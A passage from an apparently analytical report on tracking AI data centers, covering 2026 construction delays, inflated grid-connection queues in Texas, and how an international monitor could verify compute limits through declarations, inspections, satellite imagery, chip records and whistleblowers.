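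The companies denied the delays. OpenAI said its construction programme was "on schedule", Oracle said each of its data centers for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and the developer SB Energy said the same of Milam County. None of the statements Tom's Hardware quoted included a date for a building, so outsiders can't check them. Later evidence is closer to SynMax's view. Epoch AI's entry for Shackelford shows no IT power yet, and its June table projected the first 310,000 H100e for January 1, 2027, and gave no opening date for Milam County.

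The 40% figure is a forecast of the share of projects "at risk", not the share of capacity. In January, SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* estimated that completions in 2026 would fall at least 4 GW, or about 18%, short of a 22.6 GW target. The share of capacity is smaller partly because a project can open three months late but still within the year.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline Climate, a data company, expected delays at up to half of the data center projects worldwide that were due in 2026. Up to 11 GW of that capacity showed no signs of construction in February. Sightline estimated that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so those projects were very unlikely to open before 2027.

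The research firm SemiAnalysis objected to how journalists used Sightline's figures. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) argued that most of the projects on Sightline's list were speculative and were never going to open in 2026. Sightline had counted about 5 GW under construction in the United States, but SemiAnalysis found more than that at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for colocation sites.

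Both sides could be right, because half of all announcements can be late without affecting a forecast that never included them. But a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate, and SemiAnalysis sells the model it was defending. The objection applies less to SynMax, which checks images of each site, although its list also includes many projects with no visible work. In January it had seen no land clearing for 79% of its 2027 targets.

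The firms also use different signs of completion. At the Nebius campus in New Jersey, the developer originally planned to deliver 50 MW by September 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated for SemiAnalysis, based on the rooftop chillers, that the first 25 MW arrived in about October and the rest in January or February 2026. Yet the cooling units were still cold during SynMax's drone flight of March 9. The chillers could have been installed before the servers were running. A forecaster who used SemiAnalysis's dates for when compute became available would have been too early, even if those dates were right for the building.

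Some delays have causes that forecasters can find in pipeline filings but not in images of the site. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver its Stargate campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis pushed its forecast for first power there back to 2029, because the campus depended on a gas pipeline that faced a full federal review and had no viable route around state land. Epoch AI's November ranking still projected that the campus would be finished, at 1,750 MW, in 2028.

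### Microsoft's pause in Wisconsin

Outside observers can detect a halt in construction more easily than they can interpret it. Epoch AI took Microsoft's January 2025 pause in the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin as a sign of delay, but another observer could have interpreted it as a cancellation.

That would have been a serious mistake. By April 2026 the campus had an estimated 450,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's June table projected 890,000 by February 2027. It is now the largest planned campus on Epoch AI's list. The images were good evidence that the second phase had stopped, but they couldn't show why or for how long.

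Errors in opening dates matter a great deal because the market is growing so quickly. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a three-month error changes the expected size of the largest site by a factor of 1.35, about as much as the usual error in a site's capacity. For sites that don't hold the record, Cottier allowed for an error of six months, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8. At Ajman, Khazna delayed its completion date by about 15 months.

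### Why requests for grid connections overstate demand

Grid planners start from requests for future connections, which they receive years before construction starts, but many of the proposed projects will never be built. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had 63 GW of requests from large customers at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT (2026) put the total at more than 438 GW in mid-2026, nearly 90% of it from data centers. That was about five times the highest demand the grid had ever served, 85.5 GW.

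The Texas queue can overstate future demand, partly because companies only had to fill out an information form to join it (Texas Tribune 2026). Developers also apply for the same project in several places. McEntush (2026) calls this routine in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and adds that many of the projects have no customer yet.

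Suppose an AI company wants 500 MW and five developers compete to host it. Each requests a 500 MW grid connection for its own site, and two also request one for a second site. The queue now contains seven requests totaling 3.5 GW, seven times the real demand.

Secrecy makes the duplicates hard to spot. If the developers have signed NDAs with the customer and applied through shell companies, the seven requests may contain no sign that they are for the same customer. Officials voting on a single project may not know who the customer is either. In Hood County, Texas, a developer asked commissioners to support a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without telling them which company was behind it.

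A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. They must also prove that they control the site and must pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, according to Kern. The law should remove many of the cheapest requests. But the disclosure rule covers only Texas, so a developer also applying in Ohio doesn't have to mention it. The rule also may not catch different developers pursuing the same tenant, because it covers only each applicant's own requests.

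ERCOT has started to separate firmer projects from the rest. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reported that in September ERCOT sorted the requests for its first group study.

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Demand | Share of the demand sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load (conditional) | 204 | 66.4 GW | 13% |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | 26% |
| Excluded from the first study | 373 | 302.2 GW | 61% |

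Some of the excluded 302 GW may still be built, because ERCOT expects most of the queue to be eligible for later studies. The 66.4 GW is not a forecast either, and is about 17 times the large-customer load that ERCOT observed in operation in March. That load was 3.9 GW, according to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, lli-radar's compilation of ERCOT slides. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that much of the load in the queue "will not actually come here". ERCOT was due to report by December 10 on which projects remain eligible for the first study.

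### What a list of real construction sites adds

A planner can use an outside list of data center sites to check companies' requests for power against what has been built. If a company has asked for 500 MW in 2027 and the site is still a field in December 2026, the date is almost certainly wrong. If a developer has made two requests and steel is in place at only one of the sites, the planner has reason to ask whether both requests are real. A national list can also show that an applicant in Texas is already building a similar campus in another state, which Senate Bill 6 doesn't require it to disclose.

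By tracking individual projects, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis classified 311 GW of the more than 410 GW in ERCOT's queue in April, or about three-quarters, as "phantom" demand. Outsiders can't check that number because ERCOT publishes only totals from its queue and SemiAnalysis sells its data.

Epoch AI's free list is much smaller, with 15 sites in Texas, but an outsider can check each one. Its 99 sites worldwide total 20.4 GW of facility power, less than a third of ERCOT's top category. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI counts only existing capacity and ERCOT includes projects for later years. The gap still makes it doubtful that Texas alone will connect 66 GW of new data centers within a few years.

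The list also allows a rough estimate of worldwide demand. If average use is 60 to 80% of capacity, the 99 sites draw 12 to 16 GW. They have about 46% of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79%), so all AI data centers would have about 44 GW of facility power (range 26 to 68 GW). At the central figure, average demand would be 27 to 35 GW. This assumes that the unlisted sites get as much compute from each megawatt as the listed ones. They probably get less because more of their chips are old, so the true figure is probably higher.

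Planners can't calculate demand on the grid by adding up a list of sites, because some campuses generate part of their own electricity. Kern describes a Chevron power plant for Microsoft in Texas that doesn't use the grid. A site with its own gas turbines may need only backup power from the local utility, or none. Grid planners also have to look further ahead than satellite images allow, because a major power line can take longer to approve and build than a data center. For the years after 2028, they still depend on companies' requests for power, which are more reliable when applicants have to pay a deposit, name their customer and disclose what they have requested elsewhere.

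## Monitoring compute under AI rules and agreements

A monitor is a government office or international body that checks whether companies or countries are following a rule on AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Unlike a forecaster, who can work with an incomplete list of AI data centers, a monitor needs a list of every site large enough to break the rule, because a violation could happen at any site left off. It also needs a way to detect undeclared data centers, which are sites that operators should have reported under the rule but did not.

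Trackers' lists of AI compute are incomplete. Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, up from 26% in March, and it deliberately leaves out most sites under 100 MW. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete list either. Only about 36% of eligible data centers reported in the EU's first round. But a monitor can have powers that a tracker lacks, such as requiring manufacturers to hand over shipping records and sending inspectors into a building.

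No international agreement limits AI training yet, so most work on monitoring concerns proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight of them. Four would ban training runs above a set number of operations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. Three of the four would also license or monitor clusters above a certain size. The strictest sets that size at 16 H100s, and the other two at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 50 and 500 H100e if those figures refer to 8-bit operations. A monitor would then have to know about clusters hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a typical site on Epoch AI's list.

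### From a declaration to an inspection

The proposals borrow much of their procedure from nuclear arms control. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Each country declares its AI data centers, with their locations, owners and chips.
2. The monitor compares the declared sites with satellite images, and the declared chips with the records of manufacturers and customs offices.
3. If something doesn't match, the monitor asks the country to explain.
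4. If the explanation is unconvincing, the monitor asks to inspect the site. Declared sites also get routine inspections.

Suppose a country declares ten sites with 800,000 H100e in total, but manufacturers' records show that companies there have received one million. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, the undeclared 200,000 H100e would need about 160 MW, enough power for a large site. But a fifth of a country's chips could easily be waiting for installation, since in late 2025 a single quarter's deliveries came to nearly a third of all the AI chips that customers had ever received. A declaration would therefore have to include chips in storage.

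Outside estimates are too rough to reveal a 20% gap in this comparison, because most of Epoch AI's sales figures are uncertain by a factor of 1.5. The monitor would need the manufacturers' shipping records. Satellite images can typically check the declared size of a single site only to within a factor of about 1.4.

Inspectors can be much more exact. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that they count the chips at each declared site and install cameras so that none leave unnoticed. They wouldn't have to open every rack. A site with 100,000 H100e in Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks would have about 550 racks. If 5% of the racks were missing their chips, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one of them. Nuclear inspectors aim for a similar probability, 90 to 95%, with the most sensitive materials.

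A declaration can be useful even if it is false. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that detailed reports force a dishonest state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. For example, Syria told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Similarly, a country that declared the wrong chips at a site could contradict its own customs records.

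Arms control treaties also made satellite images more useful. Several banned states from interfering with one another's satellites, and some required states to display missiles, for instance by opening the roof of a missile shelter. An AI agreement could similarly require operators to leave the cooling equipment at declared sites uncovered.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a version of this procedure for decades to check that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Countries declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then visit, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. In 2024 the IAEA applied these checks in 190 countries, carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

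IAEA analysts routinely use satellite images to check the accuracy and completeness of what countries report, plan field work, follow changes at known sites and look for possible undeclared activities, according to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* says this planning includes visits in which inspectors compare a facility with the design its operator declared. An organization monitoring AI compute could likewise use images to learn how many buildings a declared campus has before its inspectors arrive.

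Early IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites. Baker recounts that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under ordinary inspection agreements, and the agency did not notice. Iraq came close to making a weapon. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors ask for access to nearly any location in a country.

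Even with that access, inspectors have to know where to look. Baker found that they learn of suspect locations mainly from national intelligence agencies, and judged these tips irreplaceable. The IAEA says the information that states and organisations volunteer is a very small part of what it has. These accounts are compatible because one tip about a location can be more useful than thousands of routine reports.

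The IAEA's experience in Iran shows that inspections can provide evidence that satellite images cannot. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at each of three undeclared locations they visited in 2019 and 2020, and the agency has sought an explanation since. After Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency had no direct access to them. Newsday reported that the agency turned to commercial satellite images and saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to an IAEA (2026) report.

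Proving that a country has no undeclared sites is slow even when the country cooperates. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force with the IAEA. More than 25 years after Additional Protocols were introduced, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them (55%). It was still evaluating whether 61 others had any undeclared material or activity, though an open evaluation is not an accusation.

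An AI agreement would be harder to check than a nuclear one in one respect, because inspectors can find uranium particles long after the material has gone, whereas AI chips leave no comparable trace. The inspectors' workload would depend on the minimum size of site the agreement covered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is at most about the number of sites the IAEA visits. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW was 10,000 to 30,000, or 8 to 23 times the number of IAEA sites. Most of these would hold no AI chips, but inspectors might have to confirm that.

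### Detecting sites of different sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping declared sites from breaking the agreement, bringing newly made chips under the monitor's control, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They conclude that finding undeclared chips becomes unworkable first as the relevant amount of compute shrinks, because a small site looks like an ordinary building.

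They rated three physical detection methods at four sizes of site, assuming nobody is trying to hide the site. The table gives their ratings and power estimates. The last column shows how many operations each site could perform in a 90-day training run at one-third of its peak speed.

| Site (H100e) | Power | Satellite images | Aerial images | Power data | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
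| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Work | Partly work | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Partly work | Partly work | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail | 5 × 10²³ |

The methods become less reliable when sites are deliberately concealed, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a monitor could not rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

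The ratings for images depend mostly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but would normally have a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1,000 H100e, operators typically use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Aerial photographs are sharper and can show a building from the side, which helps distinguish some of these sites from other buildings. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

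Power data have a similar weakness. A data center draws a high, steady load, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But a steady 10 MW load could also come from a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, averaging 75 MW each. A 100 kW load would not stand out among those of millions of ordinary customers.

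Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 H100e limit for satellite images rests on a single analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centers in images. It found every data center above 10 MW in his sample, and the four it missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

That result is weaker than it sounds as evidence that a monitor could find undeclared sites. Recognising data centers in a sample is easier than finding them across a whole country, because a search also produces false alarms. If software examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 buildings to rule out. The software also doesn't distinguish data centers with AI chips from other data centers. So although satellite images are rated "work" at 10,000 H100e, they are probably more a promising first filter than a reliable way to search.

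### What 100,000 H100e looks like on the ground

The estimate of 100 MW for 100,000 H100e assumes 1,000 H100e per megawatt. At the ratios Epoch AI estimates for existing sites, the same compute would need about 81 MW at Abilene, 127 MW at New Carlisle and 210 MW at Huawei's Horinger campus. These figures are close to the 100 MW threshold for Epoch AI's list, so the list could omit a site with 100,000 H100e even if nobody was hiding it.

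Newer chips shrink it further. At the ratio Epoch AI projects for the Shackelford campus in Texas, 100,000 H100e would need only 39 MW.

This trend also affects the limit of 10,000 H100e. An image shows cooling equipment, so what an analyst can detect depends on a site's power capacity. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today would hold about 41,000 in three years (10,000 × 1.6³) and look much the same from above.

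The compute needed to train a model of a given ability is falling as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce it about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed roughly 1,000 in 2024. Together, the two trends increase the effective training capacity of a 10 MW site by a factor of about 4.8 a year. A limit that protects against a particular danger would have to fall over time, towards sites too small to monitor with satellite images.

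### The largest cluster that could go undeclared

Chip production limits how much compute can go undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect a monitor could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced.

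They call the units "chips", but 20.2 million is also Epoch AI's estimate of the world total in H100e in March 2026, so the figures are almost certainly in H100e. A million H100e would be only about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

Lowering the bound from 4.5 million to one million H100e is a judgement rather than a calculation. Without it, the bound is 4.5 million, about three times the compute of Colossus 2. Even 4.5 million could be too low, because tracing a chip to its owner doesn't establish where it is. The sites on Epoch AI's list held 5.2 million H100e in March, so at least 10.5 million of the traced H100e were somewhere else. Companies can also resell chips, and Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China (290,000 to 1.6 million H100e) extends above the one-million bound. The bound is more useful after a country has declared its chips and inspectors have counted them, because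 only then is a traced chip's location known.

A million H100e at one site would need about 810 MW at Abilene's ratio of power to compute, almost as much as the whole Abilene campus. Outsiders would very likely notice it. The bound therefore matters more for chips spread over many smaller sites, such as 100 sites of 10,000 H100e, each at the limit of what satellite images can detect.

How much small sites matter depends on how well companies can train one model across several of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that Google trained Gemini models in more than one data center, and expects distributed training to become practical for a state that is willing to pay extra. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100s would then be as worrying as one site of 100,000, and each small site would draw only about as much power as 5,500 American homes. An agreement that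 made large sites conspicuous would give violators a reason to use small ones. Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm until late 2027, but its forecast was about companies free to build where they liked.

### Images, chip records and people

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommends that international organizations use satellite images as one layer of verification, and cites the IAEA's imagery team as evidence that this can work. FAS considers images particularly useful in countries that publish little, such as China and Saudi Arabia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of data centers, partly on the grounds that images would probably not reveal an AI site that a government had disguised.

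Its other two arguments are about efficiency. First, most data centers have no AI chips. More than 80% of the industry's power went to other computing, according to a 2024 figure, and a rule that covered every data center above 5 MW could force governments to open buildings that hold classified networks. Second, chips are easier to track from the start, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. If a monitor registered every chip as it left the factory, it would only need to search for chips made before the agreement.

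The two positions concern different actors, so they are closer than they appear. FAS studied companies that were building in the open and exaggerating their progress, while the argument for tracking chips assumes a well-resourced state that wants to cheat. The same report acknowledges that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, but concludes that an international agreement would benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips.

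Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also treat satellite images as a supplement to six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, which satellite images can't do, and that several layers together would provide backup.

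*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. A country can use some of them, including satellite images, without anyone's permission. Inspections need the consent of the country under suspicion, and automatic location tracking needs rules for chip makers. The table shows what the main methods add to satellite images.

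| Method | What it adds to images | Who must cooperate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Number and type of chips sold, and the buyers | Manufacturers and customs offices | A sale doesn't show where the chips are now |
| Inspections | A count of the chips at a site | The host country | Inspectors can visit only sites they know about |
| Power data | A load that a building's appearance doesn't explain | Utilities | Many other industries have similar loads |
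| Whistleblowers | The location or purpose of a site | People who work there | Fewer people know about a small site |
| Financial records | Purchases through intermediaries | Banks | A payment doesn't show installation |

Chip records complement images because they show the total, while images show only individual sites. The US State Department's Blue Lantern program checks buyers of American military exports before and after shipment, and Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting it to AI hardware. Such checks would help because sales records end at the first buyer.

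Future chips could report their own location. A chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. This method requires new chips or an added processor, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip. Inspectors would have to count the chips already in use.

Whistleblowers can supply facts that images can't show, and governments could start paying them now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million, equal to 20% of the $415 million that Merrill Lynch paid in 2016. Baker and colleagues caution that how well such a program works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A state could also punish whistleblowers more severely than a company can.

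Combining methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. If images would reveal 70% of undeclared sites of a certain size and power data 50%, the two together would reveal 85% (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), provided they were independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. In practice they are partly related, because a small site has little cooling equipment to see and also draws little power. Power data would then add less than the calculation suggests. Whistleblowers and chip records are more valuable for small sites because they don't depend on the building's appearance or power use, although a small site also has fewer staff who could report it.

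### What location and capacity cannot show

A complete and accurate list of sites and their capacities would still leave most of a monitor's questions unanswered. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four goals. A monitor must confirm that operators' claims about how they produced their models are true, that the models meet the rules, that every known data center accounts for its computing, and that there are no hidden data centers or large hidden collections of chips. Location and capacity help mainly with the fourth goal. For the third, a known site's capacity sets an upper limit on the computing it has to account for.

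That limit is not very informative for a large site. A declared site with 100,000 H100e, running at one-third of its peak speed, performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would reach 10²⁵ operations, the ceiling in one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, in about 42 hours. The site could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so a forbidden run would use 0.5% of its annual capacity. With a ceiling of 10²⁷, the run would take 175 days and nearly half of the year's capacity, which is much harder to fit in among permitted work. The higher ceiling is therefore easier to enforce at known sites and to protect against undeclared ones.

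An observer outside the building could not distinguish such a run from permitted work. Power records could show that the chips were busy during those 42 hours, but serving customers also keeps chips busy. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult if the operator wanted to mislead the monitor.

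The main alternative is a register in which the operator records everything its chips do. The monitor would check that the register is accurate and that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. With a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, the operator of a 100,000 H100e site would have to account for more than 99.5% of a year's computing. To check an entry, the monitor could repeat part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists, and repeating the work means handling the company's code and data. A less intrusive option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have enough outside bandwidth for answering users' questions but not for a large training run.

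Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified with security features in chips and with external devices, but they expect states to be able to get around both the features and the devices until research progresses substantially. Methods that rely on people are available sooner, though their effectiveness is uncertain. Until the technical methods mature, a monitor would need far more physical access to data centers than any government now allows a foreign inspector.

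A rule about the use of existing models would be even harder to check from a list of sites. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, but running one can take far less, and a small model can run on a laptop. If the danger came from a model that someone had already trained and copied, a monitor could know the location and capacity of every large data center and still not know who was using the model.
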